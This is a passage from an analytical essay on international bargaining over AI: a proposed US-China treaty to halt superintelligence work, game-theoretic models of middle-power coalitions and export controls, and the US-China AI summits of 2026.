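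An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues write that this "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". Each member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, and the council could act only by consensus. It could amend the treaty without the approval of the other parties, who could only make recommendations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, wherever it took place. As written, the consensus rule would also let either country block a finding that it had broken the rules.

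China gets the same veto as the United States, although it is behind in AI, because a halt would fail without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so other countries have some leverage too. But the draft gives them no vote, because Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring them in by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. The council could later admit others according to their "relative negotiation advantages".

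This is an unusually frank description of how the strong would set the terms. But it is a judgement about feasibility, and Scher and colleagues don't defend it as fair. The restrictions are more equal than the votes, since the same limits on training would apply to everyone and the United States would give up its chance to extend its lead. Owners would still keep their existing chips and models, so the treaty would preserve much of today's inequality.

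The draft also tries to worsen the fallback of anyone who breaks it. As a last resort, any party could use cyberattacks or military force against a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate if the action was measured. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked afterwards. These articles would turn MAIM into law and make going alone much less attractive to a middling country, which could not stop the two council members from enforcing them. Enforcement against the United States or China would still depend on the other's willingness to risk a war.

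The treaty postpones the largest bargain, over who would control superintelligence once it was safe to build. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project might eventually develop it. Unless other countries had won seats by then, the two council members would decide when to lift the ban, and could make their consent depend on the project's terms.

### Middle powers as a bloc

In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together, because countries not at the table would be on the menu. On AI, they could negotiate as one party, build a joint system, or withhold things the leading countries need.

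Middle powers can lose by negotiating as one party. Suppose A has a fallback of 60 and two middle powers have fallbacks of 10 and 5. If A needs the consent of both, the three countries share the surplus of 25 equally, and the middle powers together get about 32. If they merge into a single negotiator with a fallback of 15, they get only 27.5, because they now claim one share of the surplus instead of two. The game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out this paradox. Merging helps if A needs the consent of only one of them, because it stops them from undercutting each other.

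A joint programme would give the middle powers something they lack separately. If it were worth 30 units and counted as the bloc's disagreement payoff, the bloc would get 35. In Ray and Vohra's treatment, however, what a coalition could achieve only limits the deals the whole group can make. The middle powers already get 32 units between them when each has a veto, so a programme worth 30 adds nothing. If it were worth 35, they would get 35, compared with 37.5 if it were a disagreement payoff. The lower figure seems more realistic for a programme that would take years to build and that its members would rather avoid.

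Withholding looks more promising. Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project mentioned that other countries could refuse to supply chip-making equipment or close their markets to American AI. If such measures cut A's fallback from 60 to 30 and the bloc's from 15 to 10, the bloc would get 40 units. But a member might accept a private offer from A, so the bloc needs a way to compensate the members that lose the most sales, probably those with the most valuable things to withhold.

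### The talks of 2026

The most important AI talks of 2026 involved only the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In May they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching China.

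The September summit produced two modest agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese list calls it the AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

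In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

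Scher and colleagues proposed reaching their treaty in stages. The two countries would begin with joint declarations and communication channels, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The measures announced in 2026 belong to the beginning of that path. None of them restricts what either country may build, so each country's fallback is much the same as before.

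Export controls have probably done more to change those fallbacks. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the chip dispute was still unresolved afterwards. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* described Beijing as trying to prevent new controls of this kind.

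In the 100-unit example, a chip ban that lowers B's fallback from 10 to 5 raises A's share from 75 to 77.5. But the ban can make sabotage more attractive. If sabotaging A's programme would leave B with 8 units, B would choose sabotage over a fallback of 5 but not over a fallback of 10. Once B is willing to sabotage the programme, A's fallback drops to 20 and its share to 56. A ban that would otherwise gain A 2.5 units can therefore leave it 19 units worse off, at least if B's saboteurs are capable enough.

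China proposed its own export controls in October 2026, publishing a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need licences, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts both technology that is already public and access to models over the internet, so it seems unlikely to worsen America's fallback nearly as much as the chip controls could worsen China's, though it gives Beijing something to trade away.

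Britain is trying to widen the negotiations. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain would pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and disclosure of risks and incidents.

| Party | Place in the talks | Position without a deal |
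|---|---|---|
| United States | All three summits of 2026 | Keeps building with a lead of some months, but is exposed to Chinese sabotage |
| China | All three summits of 2026 | Keeps building with fewer advanced chips, and is exposed to American sabotage |
| Britain | None at the summits, but leads the G20 in 2027 | Depends on choices made in Washington and Beijing, and can do little to change them alone |
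| The Netherlands and Taiwan | None at the summits | Can withhold chip-making machines and chips, at a high cost to their own industries |
| Most other countries | None at the summits | Share the risks and have little to withhold |

The compact would give more countries a say, but a seat in the G20 adds little bargaining power by itself. The United States and China could sign general principles and keep building, or refuse to sign and lose very little. Britain would have more influence if it could bring in the countries that supply the chip industry. Of these, Japan and South Korea are G20 members, the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union, and Taiwan has no seat.
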